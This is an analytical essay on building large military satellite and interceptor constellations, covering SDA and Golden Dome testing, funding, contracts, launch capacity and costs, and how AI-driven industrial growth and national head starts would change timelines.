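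Sandhoo now seems less willing to take this risk than SDA was in 2025. He said it was better to fix Northrop's software before launch, and that SDA would delay launches if this would let satellites finish checkout sooner. Such delays could shorten the total time to a working system, even though they make the launch record look worse.

### SDA's case for accepting risk

SDA argues that waiting for complete proof would take too long because potential enemies are developing new missiles. Sandhoo told Federal News Network that "you can’t wait for the thing to end before you start the next one". He expects some failures when an agency builds so many satellites, and thinks it should stop to fix each problem it finds, then continue.

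Derek Tournear, a former SDA director, said that Tranche 0 took 27 to 40 months from order to orbit, compared with a traditional eight years, according to MeriTalk. Tranche 1 took about 43 months from contract to first launch. Adding a full year of checkout would bring that to 55 months, still far less than eight years. The older programmes often built larger and more complicated satellites, so the new method does not account for all of the time saved.

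Waiting for Tranche 0's image-processing software to run in orbit before ordering Tranche 1 would have delayed the start of Tranche 1 by about three years, a long delay to accept for better information. But SDA could have kept its schedule and learned much more if the software had been ready when Tranche 0 launched. Running two stages in parallel only helps if the first produces useful results before the second's design is settled.

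SDA also has to tell users which risks it is taking. To protect the launch date, it considered delaying some capabilities and taking risks that ranged from satellites degrading early to the armed services refusing to accept them. Officials at several agencies, including military commands that will rely on the satellites, told GAO that SDA had not kept them properly informed, and some got their news from its LinkedIn posts. A commander might sensibly accept a satellite with half its planned features if he knew the rest would be missing.

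GAO's recommendations include assessing important new technologies separately, keeping a ranked list of postponed capabilities and maintaining one schedule for the whole constellation. They would not require SDA to finish one tranche before starting another. The Defense Department agreed with five of the six recommendations and partly agreed with the other, but GAO still lists all six as open. Carrying them out would mostly involve documents and data, so AI could make the work cheaper without adding much time to the programme.

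### Why interceptors need live tests

Operators can test a communications satellite on its actual job as often as they like. A laser link running at 2.5 gigabits per second can send 2.5 billion test bits each second, and a computer can compare the bits received with those sent. If the link fails, engineers can change a setting and try again. Testing a missile-tracking satellite requires a hot, fast-moving target, but operators can use rocket launches and missile tests that would have taken place anyway.

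A space-based interceptor has to leave its orbit, find a missile in flight, distinguish the missile from its hot exhaust and steer into it, destroying itself in the collision. In low orbit the interceptor travels about 8 metres in a millisecond, so even a tiny delay in its seeker or thrusters could make it miss. On the ground, engineers can show the seeker simulated images and fire the thrusters in a vacuum chamber, but they can't reproduce the whole interception. They need live tests to find out whether all the parts work together and whether their simulations are accurate.

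One hit would prove little about reliability. If engineers relied only on hits and misses, they would need 14 hits in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the interceptor works at least 80 per cent of the time, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.044. They would need 29 in a row for 90 per cent reliability. At one test a month, 14 tests would take more than a year, and a miss could force engineers to change the design.

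An industrial explosion could provide enough interceptors and target missiles for a state to run several tests in a week. But if all the interceptors had the same flaw, the state might waste the whole series before engineers had studied the first miss. Accurate simulations could reduce the number of live tests, though engineers would first need enough live results to know which simulations to trust.

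## Money, contracts and launch capacity

An interceptor that passed every live test would still need a factory, and companies rarely build one until they expect the government to buy its output. American budgets make those purchases hard to predict. In November 2026 the White House warned Congress that Golden Dome, the planned national missile-defence system, could not continue production without another $5 billion. Launch capacity is a smaller obstacle, at least for 2,000 satellites, which would need 96 Falcon 9 launches. SpaceX carried out about 165 in 2025.

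### Why companies wait for an order

Suppose a company could spend $200 million on a production line for infrared sensors. If the government orders a large constellation, the line earns $300 million over its life. If it doesn't, the company can sell the equipment for only $40 million, because hardly anyone else needs it. If *p* is the chance of an order, the company breaks even when

300p + 40(1 − p) = 200

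which gives a *p* of about 0.62. It should therefore build only if it thinks an order has at least a 62 per cent chance. If the same equipment could make cameras for cars, and was worth $150 million without the order, a one-in-three chance would be enough.

Few suppliers can be sure how much money Golden Dome will get. Congress normally funds the Pentagon one year at a time. When it is late, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps most programmes at their existing funding level. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested only $398 million for Golden Dome through the regular budget and another $17.1 billion as one-time money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that senators who write the defence budget called this a threat to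 the programme and proposed adding $9.4 billion in regular funding. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Senate's Republican leader had already said in September that the one-time money was unlikely to arrive. A supplier planning for 2027 could reasonably expect anything from no new money to $17.5 billion.

Officials have also sent mixed signals about funding. On 16 November Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, said she was not concerned about the stopgap law, because the programme had plenty of money from 2025 and had already committed it to contracts. A week later the White House told Congress that production would stall without the extra $5 billion, as Smith (2026) reports in *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*. Both may be right if the 2025 money covers current work but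 not the next orders, which matter most to a supplier deciding whether to enlarge its factory.

Under a fixed-price contract, the company also risks having to pay for overruns. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on the KC-46, a refuelling aircraft it agreed to develop at a fixed price. A company that has built 42 satellites and bids to make 2,000 has to guess how far its costs will fall. If it bids $20 million each and they cost $22 million, it loses $4 billion. The government could instead agree to pay whatever the satellites cost, but the company would then have less reason to keep costs down. An industrial explosion would make costs harder to predict, since robots might halve the cost of labour before delivery, or a rush for machinery might double the price of equipment.

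Companies invest their own money when they can see a market. Lockheed Martin has committed $423 million to a prototype of a new ground-based interceptor, alongside $660 million from the Army, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army taps Lockheed for $1.08B Future Interceptor prototype* (2026). Lockheed plans to build the interceptor on its existing Patriot line, and many countries already buy Patriot missiles, whereas a weapon that stays in orbit has only one likely customer.

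### Purchase commitments and emergency powers

A government can make waiting less attractive by promising to compensate suppliers if it cancels. For example, the Army and Navy could owe a cancellation charge of up to $4.4 billion if nobody funds production of the Tomahawk cruise missile by June 2027, according to *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026). Such charges typically repay a contractor for materials and equipment it bought in advance. They also give Congress a strong reason to keep funding the program.

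In the sensor example, if the government promised to pay $100 million should the order never come, the necessary chance of an order would fall from 62 to about 38 per cent. The promise would cost the government nothing if it placed the order, but could still be a poor bargain if the design changed and the line made the wrong sensor. That risk is greater for space-based interceptors, for which nobody has yet chosen a design, than for Tomahawks, which the United States has built for decades. For a new weapon, guarantees are safer for parts that every competing design would need, such as hardened electronics.

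Emergency powers go further. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president put defence orders ahead of civilian ones and finance new capacity through loans, grants and promises to buy. Congress has to renew the act periodically. Putting defence orders first works quickly, but only financing increases total supply, and only after the supplier has built and proven its new production line.

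An industrial explosion could reduce the need for such promises. If robots could build a sensor production line in three months instead of two years, the company could wait for the order before building it and still deliver quickly. If the robots could then move to other work, less of the investment would depend on a single customer.

But idle capacity would also become more expensive. In an economy where well-used equipment doubled in value every year, leaving a $200 million production line idle for a year would cost another $200 million in lost growth. Investors would be even less willing to keep a factory idle while they waited for Congress, so a government that wanted spare military capacity might have to own it or pay for it every year.

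### The contest to build interceptors

The US space-based interceptor programme pays companies to develop prototypes without promising to buy a fleet. In April 2026 the Space Force announced 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion in total, according to GovCon Wire's *Golden Dome Update* (2026). These are "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. The companies compete for prizes at four milestones.

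| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Congress provides $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors |
| April 2026 | Space Force announces the 12 companies |
| August 2026 | Programme's director says all 12 passed the first milestone |
| November 2026 | Bloomberg reports that officials have cut five companies from parts of the contest |
| 2027 | Planned flight tests of prototypes |
| 2028 | Target for an initial capability |
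| 2029 | Planned final test against a missile in flight |
| 2030 | Earliest planned purchases of successful systems |

The first milestone covered components on the ground, including early software and propulsion. The second requires companies to launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space. According to the Arms Control Association, each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will get another $40 million. *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026) gives the dates for the final test and purchases.

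Accounts of the first milestone conflict. General Michael Guetlein, who directs Golden Dome, announced in August that all 12 contractors had passed it. But anonymous sources told Bloomberg in November that officials had cut companies because of poor results in it. SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems were cut from the software group, and Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace from the group developing ways to fire an interceptor from a spacecraft. CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* adds that SpaceX is still competing to build hardware. A company can hold several agreements, so it could pass one part of the milestone and do badly in another.

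The 2028 target is also less ambitious than it sounds. When the Space Force announced the contracts, it promised to "demonstrate an initial capability in 2028" (Tingley, 2026, *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome*), which could take only a few prototypes. Guetlein said in September that Golden Dome's first stage, due by 2028, would mainly connect existing defences, and that newer technology would follow by 2035. A Pentagon official confirmed both dates in November. A fleet of interceptors in 2028 would be hard to reconcile with a final test in 2029 and purchases from 2030.

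This schedule gives a company little reason to build an interceptor factory now. If it has a one-in-four chance of winning the contest, and the winner has an even chance of getting a production order, its overall chance of an order is 12.5 per cent, far below the 62 per cent in the sensor example. The contest could produce a good prototype in 2029 with no factory ready to mass-produce it. The government could shorten the delay before production by paying two finalists to prepare production lines during the flight tests, but one or both lines might go unused.

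Guetlein said in July 2025 that the physics worked, but that nobody had shown the interceptors were affordable or that companies could make enough of them. Liang (2025) reports in *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* that he asked, "Can I expand the industrial base fast enough to build those satellites?" He has since said that he will not go ahead if the interceptors prove unaffordable, according to El Financiero's *Musk se queda fuera de la ‘Cúpula Dorada’* (2026). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have questioned the cost and the need.

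### $185 billion or $1.2 trillion

Guetlein puts the cost of the whole Golden Dome system at $185 billion over ten years, $10 billion more than the administration's first figure. The increase came from the Pentagon's decision to speed up some of the space systems, including a military data network. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

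Most of the difference comes from the interceptors. CBO assumed the system would have to stop ten long-range missiles launched almost together, hitting them while their engines were still burning, in the first three to five minutes of flight. Because only a few satellites would be close enough at any moment, CBO estimated the system would need 7,800 armed satellites, or 780 for each missile. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

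The arithmetic shows how much of the cost is replacement:

- first constellation: 7,800 × $22 million = $172 billion
- replacements each year: 7,800 ÷ 5 = 1,560
- satellites over 20 years: 4 × 7,800 = 31,200
- cost of all of them: 31,200 × $22 million = $686 billion

This is close to CBO's total of about $720 billion for developing, deploying and maintaining the interceptor layer. The first constellation alone would use up nearly all of Guetlein's $185 billion, so the different time periods can't explain the gap between the two estimates.

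The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026) quotes Guetlein's reply that CBO "is not estimating what I'm building". Tom Karako, a missile-defence expert at CSIS, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors, and credited it for admitting that it did not know what Golden Dome would cost. In September Guetlein said that the priority was defence against a smaller attack, either one by a rogue state or one aimed at the country's leaders. A system built for that might need far fewer satellites.

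But the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on the design, so outsiders can't check whether $185 billion would pay for it. Senators want an independent estimate within 90 days of their budget bill becoming law. Until then, CBO's figure is the better guide to the cost of the president's original order. Guetlein's figure is a claim about a smaller system that he has mostly kept secret. He defends the secrecy by saying that hackers began attacking the programme's contractors two days after the Senate confirmed him (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*).

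If automation cut the price per satellite by four-fifths, the 31,200 satellites would cost $137 billion instead of $686 billion. But an enemy with similar factories could build more missiles, and on CBO's assumptions, every ten additional missiles it could launch together would require about 7,800 more satellites.

### What 2,000 tracking satellites would cost

In July 2026 the Space Development Agency ordered 36 tracking satellites for about $1.75 billion, or $49 million each. At that price, 2,000 would cost $97 billion, about 9 per cent of the $1.072 trillion that congressional committees approved for the Pentagon for fiscal 2027. Replacing 400 a year would cost about $19 billion annually. The agency's communications satellites cost about $14 million each.

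The tracking price covers more than hardware. An earlier contract with L3Harris (2025), worth up to $843 million for 18 satellites, included ground software, operations and support. A constellation of 2,000 satellites would not need 100 times as much software as one of 20, so the average cost should fall as the order grows, and the learning curve should lower it further.

Suppose a third of the July price, or $583 million, covers design, software and other work that doesn't grow with the order. The remaining cost is about $32 million per satellite. If that average falls by 10 per cent each time the order doubles, it drops to about $18 million for an order of 2,000, and the whole constellation costs about $36 billion. If it falls by only 5 per cent, the total is about $49 billion. Either rate would bring the total well below $97 billion without an industrial explosion.

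The price per satellite has not yet fallen this way in SDA's recent orders. Seven months before the July order, the agency ordered 72 tracking satellites for about $3.5 billion, also $49 million each (Space Development Agency, 2025). But four teams shared that order and two companies shared the July one, so each had only about 18 satellites to build. The government would probably pay less per satellite if it ordered 200 of a fixed design from one company, although it would then depend heavily on that company.

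Interceptors could cost either more or less than tracking satellites. They might not need as capable a wide-view sensor, and a very large order would favour mass production. But each one would need a seeker and enough propulsion to chase a missile, and it would have to work immediately after years of waiting in orbit. CBO's $22 million is an assumption about a product that doesn't exist, whereas companies have accepted SDA's price of $49 million.

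### Getting 2,000 satellites into orbit

Launch used to account for a large part of the expected cost of space-based interceptors. According to Defense News (2025), older studies estimated that a constellation of 1,300 to 2,000 interceptors would cost $264 billion to $831 billion over 20 years, including $116 billion to $335 billion for launch. In May 2025 CBO lowered the total to between $161 billion and $542 billion to reflect cheaper rockets. If cheaper launch explains the whole reduction, launch's share of the cost fell from over 40 per cent to about 8 per cent.

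The same is true of the example constellation. If each rocket carries 21 satellites, as SDA's do, 2,000 satellites would need 96 launches. At an assumed $80 million each, the launches would cost $7.7 billion, about 8 per cent of the price of 2,000 tracking satellites.

Falcon 9 already flies often enough to support a military surge. At its 2025 rate, 96 launches would take seven months if the government used every flight, or a little over two years if it used a quarter of them. SpaceX kept launching Starlink satellites at about the same weekly rate in early 2026. Most Falcon 9 flights carry Starlink, so a surge would mainly delay SpaceX's own network, and the company would presumably want compensation. After the surge, launching 400 replacement satellites a year would take about 19 flights annually.

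Like a factory, a launch system needs equipment, supplies and permission to operate. The table shows roughly what 96 Falcon 9 launches in one year would require, assuming each pad needs five days between launches.

| Requirement | Amount for 96 launches in a year | How to get more |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets | Reused first stages and 96 new upper stages | Expand the rocket factory |
| Pads | Two | Build or convert pads, after environmental review |
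| Propellant | About 50,000 tonnes | Expand ordinary industrial supply |
| Range time | A cleared area of sea and sky about every four days | Share the area with aircraft, ships and other rockets |
| Licences | Approval for the flight path and the number of launches | Obtain a government decision |

Limits on launches could constrain a surge more than the supply of rockets. SDA launches from Vandenberg, a military base on the Californian coast, because rockets there can fly south over the ocean into near-polar orbits. In October 2025 the Air Force doubled the number of launches SpaceX may make from the base to 100 a year, despite objections from the state's coastal regulator. A one-year surge of 96 military launches would use almost all of them. Building more Falcon 9s would not by itself get around this limit, but the government could raise it again or move some launches to Florida.

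Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, could reduce the number of launches. By the end of 2025 it had made 11 test flights and released dummy satellites, but it had not put a working satellite into orbit. A state could plan the example constellation around Falcon 9 and treat any Starship launches as extra capacity. If one Starship carried 105 satellites, 2,000 would need only 20 launches. But SDA puts 21 satellites in each orbital plane, so the 105 would have to spread across five planes. They could do that by burning a lot of fuel or by drifting apart, which could take months.

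Starship would matter much more for the constellation in CBO's estimate. If each Falcon 9 carried 21 interceptors, launching all 7,800 would take 372 flights, more than twice as many as the rocket made in 2025, and replacements would take another 75 a year. Heavier interceptors would require more flights. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, also limits how often Starship can fly. In May 2025 it raised the maximum at SpaceX's Texas site from 5 to 25 launches a year.

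### What abundance could not decide

AI and automation could remove many of the physical limits on launch. Robots could build upper stages and pads, and software could schedule launches closer together. More frequent launches would still bring more noise and falling debris, and close the airspace more often. AI could write an environmental review in a day. Somebody would still have to decide how much disruption nearby residents and airlines should accept, although a government at war might decide that in hours.

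AI could likewise shorten some delays over money but not others. It could produce an independent cost estimate for Golden Dome long before the senators' 90-day deadline, but only if the Pentagon gave it the design. It could also lower the price of interceptors enough for Guetlein to consider them affordable. But it could not settle whether the United States should put weapons in orbit, or make a new Congress honour the previous one's spending plans. Some of the political delay is useful, because committing $700 billion to an unproven weapon may be a mistake.

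A government could make some smaller decisions early without committing to a whole constellation. For example, it could complete the environmental review for a higher launch rate and offer cancellation guarantees to makers of the scarcest parts. A $100 million guarantee for each of the nine components that PwC found in short supply would put $900 million at risk, less than 1 per cent of the price of 2,000 tracking satellites.

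## How long a whole constellation would take, and what a head start is worth

Guarantees and reviews of that kind shorten the wait before a factory opens, and AI and robots could shorten many of the steps that follow. Even so, a state that starts with a modest satellite industry would probably wait years for 2,000 satellites. On the assumptions below, the wait would be about six and a half years if output doubled every year, and just under five if the state also halved its lead time. If a rival with the same industry started six months later, it would also finish six months later.

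### Speeding up part of a schedule

Suppose the steps of a project follow one another and AI makes some of them faster. If those steps take up a share *p* of the schedule and become *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

The part of a schedule that AI can't speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest, a constraint computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI made half of a schedule ten times faster, the whole would be only 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times faster. A four-year project would take about 26 months, and it would still take 24 months if AI did its half instantly.

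*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to AI that designs computer hardware. If producing the design takes 20 per cent of a project's time, an AI that does it 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast, and even an AI that did it instantly would make the project only 1.25 times as fast. The 20 per cent is an illustration, and the share of time that AI could shorten would be larger if it also helped with specifications, debugging and verification.

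*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a version for several steps that speed up by different amounts. If step *i* takes a share *w*ᵢ of the original time and becomes *s*ᵢ times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

The table applies this to a satellite programme with a three-year lead time. All the times and speed-ups are assumptions.

| Step | Time now | Speed-up | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
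| Design and software | 12 months | 4× | 3 months |
| Parts, tooling and first build | 12 months | 2× | 6 months |
| Qualification testing | 6 months | 1.2× | 5 months |
| Launch and checkout of a pilot batch | 6 months | 1.5× | 4 months |
| Whole lead time | 36 months | 2× | 18 months |

If AI then did all the design and software work instantly, the lead time would fall only from 18 months to 15. Testing and checkout take half of the shortened 18-month schedule, so halving that time would save four and a half months.

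Running more copies of the AI might not speed up the work that is left. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to work that people share with AI agents, and treats the part that needs new human judgement as the share that can't speed up. Extra agents don't shorten that part, but they can do more routine work in the same time. For satellites, that would mean producing more each year without finishing the first one any sooner. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes a similar argument about whole economies, where "weak links" limit growth.

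When steps run in parallel, the formula applies only to the critical path, which is the longest chain of dependent steps. It overstates the gain if speeding up that chain leaves another one as the longest.

### From the first satellite to the 2,000th

If a factory starts by making *r* satellites a year and its output doubles every *D* years, the number it has built after *t* years is

N = r × (D/ln 2) × (2^(t/D) − 1)

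Annual output after *t* years is *r* × 2^(*t*/*D*), and the formula adds up everything made by then. The calculation uses five assumed inputs.

| Assumed input | Value | Nearest real figure |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 2,000 satellites | SDA plans at least 300 to 500 |
| Satellite life | 5 years | SDA's design life |
| Output when production starts | 150 a year | Tranche 1 has 154 satellites in total |
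| Doubling time | 1 or 2 years | Binder's estimates for automated industry |
| Lead time | 3 years | Tranche 1 took about 43 months from contract to first launch |

The two doubling times come from part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The calculation also assumes that every satellite works and that a rocket is always available.

At a constant 150 a year, the state would never finish, because with five-year lives the constellation could never exceed 750.

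Reaching 2,000 takes about 5.0 years of production if output doubles every two years, and about 3.4 years if it doubles every year. Adding the three-year lead time brings the totals to about 8.0 and 6.4 years.

| | Output doubles every 2 years | Output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time of 3 years | 8.0 years | 6.4 years |
| Lead time of 1.5 years | 6.5 years | 4.9 years |

Halving the lead time saves 1.5 years, about as much as the 1.6 years saved by halving the doubling time. But a government can do a good deal to shorten one programme's lead time, and has much less control over how fast the whole economy doubles.

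These totals cover the time until the factory finishes the 2,000th satellite. Launching and checking out the last batch would take several more months. Isolated failures would add less time. If one satellite in twenty never worked, a factory whose output doubled every year would need less than a month to build the extra ones.

Because output keeps growing, most of the satellites would be built toward the end. If output doubled every year, the state would have built about 216 satellites after one year of production, 649 after two and 1,515 after three. The second thousand would take just over ten months. A state that needed only 650 satellites for useful coverage would have it well over a year before the constellation was complete.

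By the end, the factory would be making about 1,540 satellites a year, nearly four times the 400 the state needs as replacements. Launching them would take 73 Falcon 9 flights a year, less than half the number SpaceX flew in 2025. The surplus factory capacity is a bigger problem than launch, unless the robots and machines can move to other work.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows how the total time, including the three-year lead time, depends on the starting rate. The times allow for satellites that reach the end of their lives before the state finishes the constellation.

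| Satellites a year at the start | No growth | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | never (250 at most) | 11.1 years | 7.8 years |
| 150 | never (750 at most) | 8.0 years | 6.4 years |
| 500 | 7.0 years | 5.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 3,640 (Starlink's rate) | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |

A state that could use a production line like Starlink's would gain almost nothing from an industrial explosion, because nearly all of the three and a half years it would need to complete the constellation would be lead time. A state starting at 50 satellites a year would finish in under eight years if production grew, but would never finish if it didn't.

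While output is growing, halving the starting production rate adds roughly one doubling time, or slightly less, to the time needed to build a constellation. If output doubles every year, a state that built a second factory of the same size in advance would finish just under a year sooner. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* contains a similar result for the whole economy. In a simple model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13 per cent, roughly what America now invests in structures, equipment and housing, and still doubles in about twelve years if the share is only 0.1 per cent.

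The date when growth begins matters even if growth is eventually fast. Binder expects an economy's first doubling to take four to five years. If satellite output stayed at 150 a year for the first two years of production and then doubled every year, reaching 2,000 satellites would take 5.2 years of production, compared with 3.4 if the doubling began immediately. If the slow period fell within the lead time, it would add no delay.

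But a satellite industry might be able to grow this fast before the wider economy does. If it multiplied its output by 1.4 to 2.2 each year, as in the most comparable wartime cases, it would double every 11 to 25 months, a range that includes both the one-year and two-year doubling times assumed here. A government with emergency powers might therefore build 2,000 satellites as quickly as calculated here without an industrial explosion, as long as the supply of scarce parts kept up. The industrial explosion matters far more for 20,000 satellites. Production would take 11.6 years if output doubled every two years and 6.6 years if it doubled every year, so the faster growth would save five years, while halving the lead time would still save only one and a half.

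### The head start formula

A state may care less about how long a constellation takes than about whether a rival gets one too. If two economies are equal and both double every *D* years, but one began *L* years earlier, the leader's output is larger by a factor of

ratio = 2^(L/D)

| Head start | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 1 year | 2× | 1.4× |
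| 2 years | 4× | 2× |

Binder uses the case of a two-year head start, with output doubling every year, to argue that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. It would not need workers to build its arsenal, so even a state with a small population could field great firepower if it had enough raw materials.

The ratio stays the same as long as both economies grow at the same pace. In the constellation calculation, with yearly doubling, a rival six months behind would have about 1,350 satellites when the leader finished its 2,000th. A rival two years behind would have about 340. The first rival would catch up six months later and the second two years later, unless the leader kept expanding its constellation or stopped the rivals by force.

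A fourfold advantage in total output also doesn't necessarily mean four times as many satellites. At SDA's latest price for tracking satellites, 2,000 would cost about 9 per cent of one year's American defence budget. A rival with a quarter of that budget could buy the same number for 36 per cent of its own annual budget, spread over several years. That would be painful but possible, particularly if the rival cared more about satellites than about ships or aircraft. The output ratio is a better guide when both sides put everything into the same weapon.

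### When rivals are not equal

If the rival starts with more industry, the leader's advantage is the ratio divided by how many times larger the rival's industry is. With yearly doubling, a one-year head start only makes the leader equal to a rival that started with twice the industry. Against a rival that started with three times as much, the leader would need a head start of about 19 months.

National income is a poor measure of a country's head start, because growth in Binder's model depends on machinery, metals and construction. A poorer country with more machine tools could start ahead of a richer one. Most of the American capital that this growth doesn't need is in housing, offices, shops and hospitals. Even if a planner could demolish it and reuse every component, energy output would first double only a few months sooner.

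Countries may also grow at different speeds. Suppose equipment in both countries produces its own value in a year, but new factories take two years to build in the leading country and nine months in its rival. These are close to the build times Denain and Rivière give for the West and China. With these numbers, the delay equation in part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives doubling times of about 20 months for the leader and 13 months for the rival. If the leader starts a year earlier, the rival catches up a little over three years after the leader began, possibly before the leader has finished its constellation.

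*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that any country that waived permits and grew as fast as it could would soon have most of the world's industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian states might do this more readily, because they can ignore environmental rules and force their people to save more. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss whether such states could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial one. But raising reinvestment above about 70 per cent of output adds little to growth, so a democracy that reinvested half in an emergency might not fall far behind.

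Shared suppliers can also shrink a lead. If both sides buy laser terminals from a company that can't expand, neither can get more of them by adding robots, and the company or its government decides who is served first. A leader may even depend on its rival for materials. An American satellite industry that doubled every year would still need gallium, nearly all of which comes from China.

A head start in AI lasts only until the rival gets AI of similar quality. If output doubles every year and the rival copies the leader's model six months later, the leader's output is about 1.4 times the rival's, and the gap is smaller if the rival has better factories.

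### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Some researchers think that a lead could grow until one country dominated the world. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts growth of tens of per cent a year and argues that, within a decade at most, the leaders' economies would dwarf those of the countries behind. The prediction depends on how fast the others grow. At 30 per cent a year, an economy would grow almost 14-fold in ten years, making it about ten times as large as one that started at the same size but grew at 3 per cent. But if a rival also grew at 30 per cent and was two years behind, the leader would be only 1.7 times as large.

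Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how the gap could widen even if everyone had the same technology. Davidson, who calls the post speculative, starts from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A country might get one without attacking anybody, if its growth kept accelerating. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

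Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where *Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start and *k* sets how strongly growth responds to size. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy twice as large as another stays twice as large. Here the larger one also grows faster. If two economies begin at 2 and 1, and *k* is 0.05, the larger is three times the size of the smaller after five years and 11 times after nine. After ten years the equation makes the larger one infinite, so it can only describe a period before growth meets some limit.

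Trade is the first difficulty. Countries that trade freely grow together, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow a bloc containing everyone else. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output. He thinks America could get there, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. A 25 per cent share cannot literally rise eightfold, but the figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's does, going from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

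The head start formula assumes here that industry in the rest of the world doesn't grow. A country with a quarter of world industry would then need about 19 months to reach half if its industry doubled every year, and over three years if it doubled every two years. Either lead is much longer than the six months people often discuss for AI.

Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. America would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, but argues that the leader would keep its share if all suffered equally, and that an economy doubling every year would recover quickly. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually. This reply seems inadequate for military hardware, because a country that loses its only source of infrared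 detectors can't build missile-tracking satellites during the recovery, even if its total output is growing fast.

Davidson also considers whether the winners would trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal owners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and the 51 might foresee this and refuse to begin. He doubts this fear would stop a single country, whose government could prevent a split, or an alliance with a common ideology.

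The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries could copy the leader. The leader has to discover new technology, while others can buy the product and take it apart. American companies would also have strong reasons to sell their AI abroad, since most of the world's factories and manual workers are there. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and the next generation of robots would then also start out in Germany. Davidson therefore thinks a country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is that America and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips.

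Military satellites are harder to copy than phones or robots because a rival can't buy one or easily take one apart in orbit. The rival could still buy many of the commercial parts, and use its own AI to work out a great deal from a satellite's orbit, size and signals.

### Whether copying could keep up

In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a critic who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argued that Davidson overestimated how much rivals could gain by copying the leader. The critic said that human engineers take months or years to understand a rival's product, and would not work faster even if the leader were inventing things 100 times faster. Spying would also become harder once AI systems had replaced the people who could leak secrets. The critic thought that even a small country could outgrow the world if it led by months or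 years and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

Davidson replied that if AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should make copying faster too. The critic, however, was imagining a rival with only human engineers or much weaker AI, while Davidson was imagining one with AI nearly as good as the leader's. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead during a software intelligence explosion might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster, in which case copying could be too slow. But he expected the leader's software progress to level off eventually, after which the rival would get AI of about the same quality and might have years to catch up industrially.

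So the disagreement is about how much the leader's industry would grow in those six months. The critic expected the leader to control more than half of the world's useful industry by then. If no other country's industry grew, a leader that began with a quarter would have to double its industry about every four months to reach half in that time. One that began with 5 per cent would have to double it every six weeks. With yearly doubling, a leader that began with a quarter would reach only 32 per cent. Davidson thought it hard to know whether doubling times under three months could come so soon. The estimates based on present technology suggest they would not, so the critic's case depends on AI inventing much faster ways to build things.

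Suppliers would also have some bargaining power. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with the next one. The critic answered that a superintelligent AI could hack ASML, buy it or hire away its suppliers. Neither had a precedent to rely on, but a company with irreplaceable machines would probably get at least a good price for them.

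Davidson applies the same reasoning to a company with a monopoly on the best AI. In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment and has nine months before a competitor catches up. To exceed the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world, it would have to double its capital every month, because nine doublings give $512 trillion. He originally thought such fast growth unlikely, since he expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. He later judged it more plausible if the industrial growth began after a software intelligence explosion.

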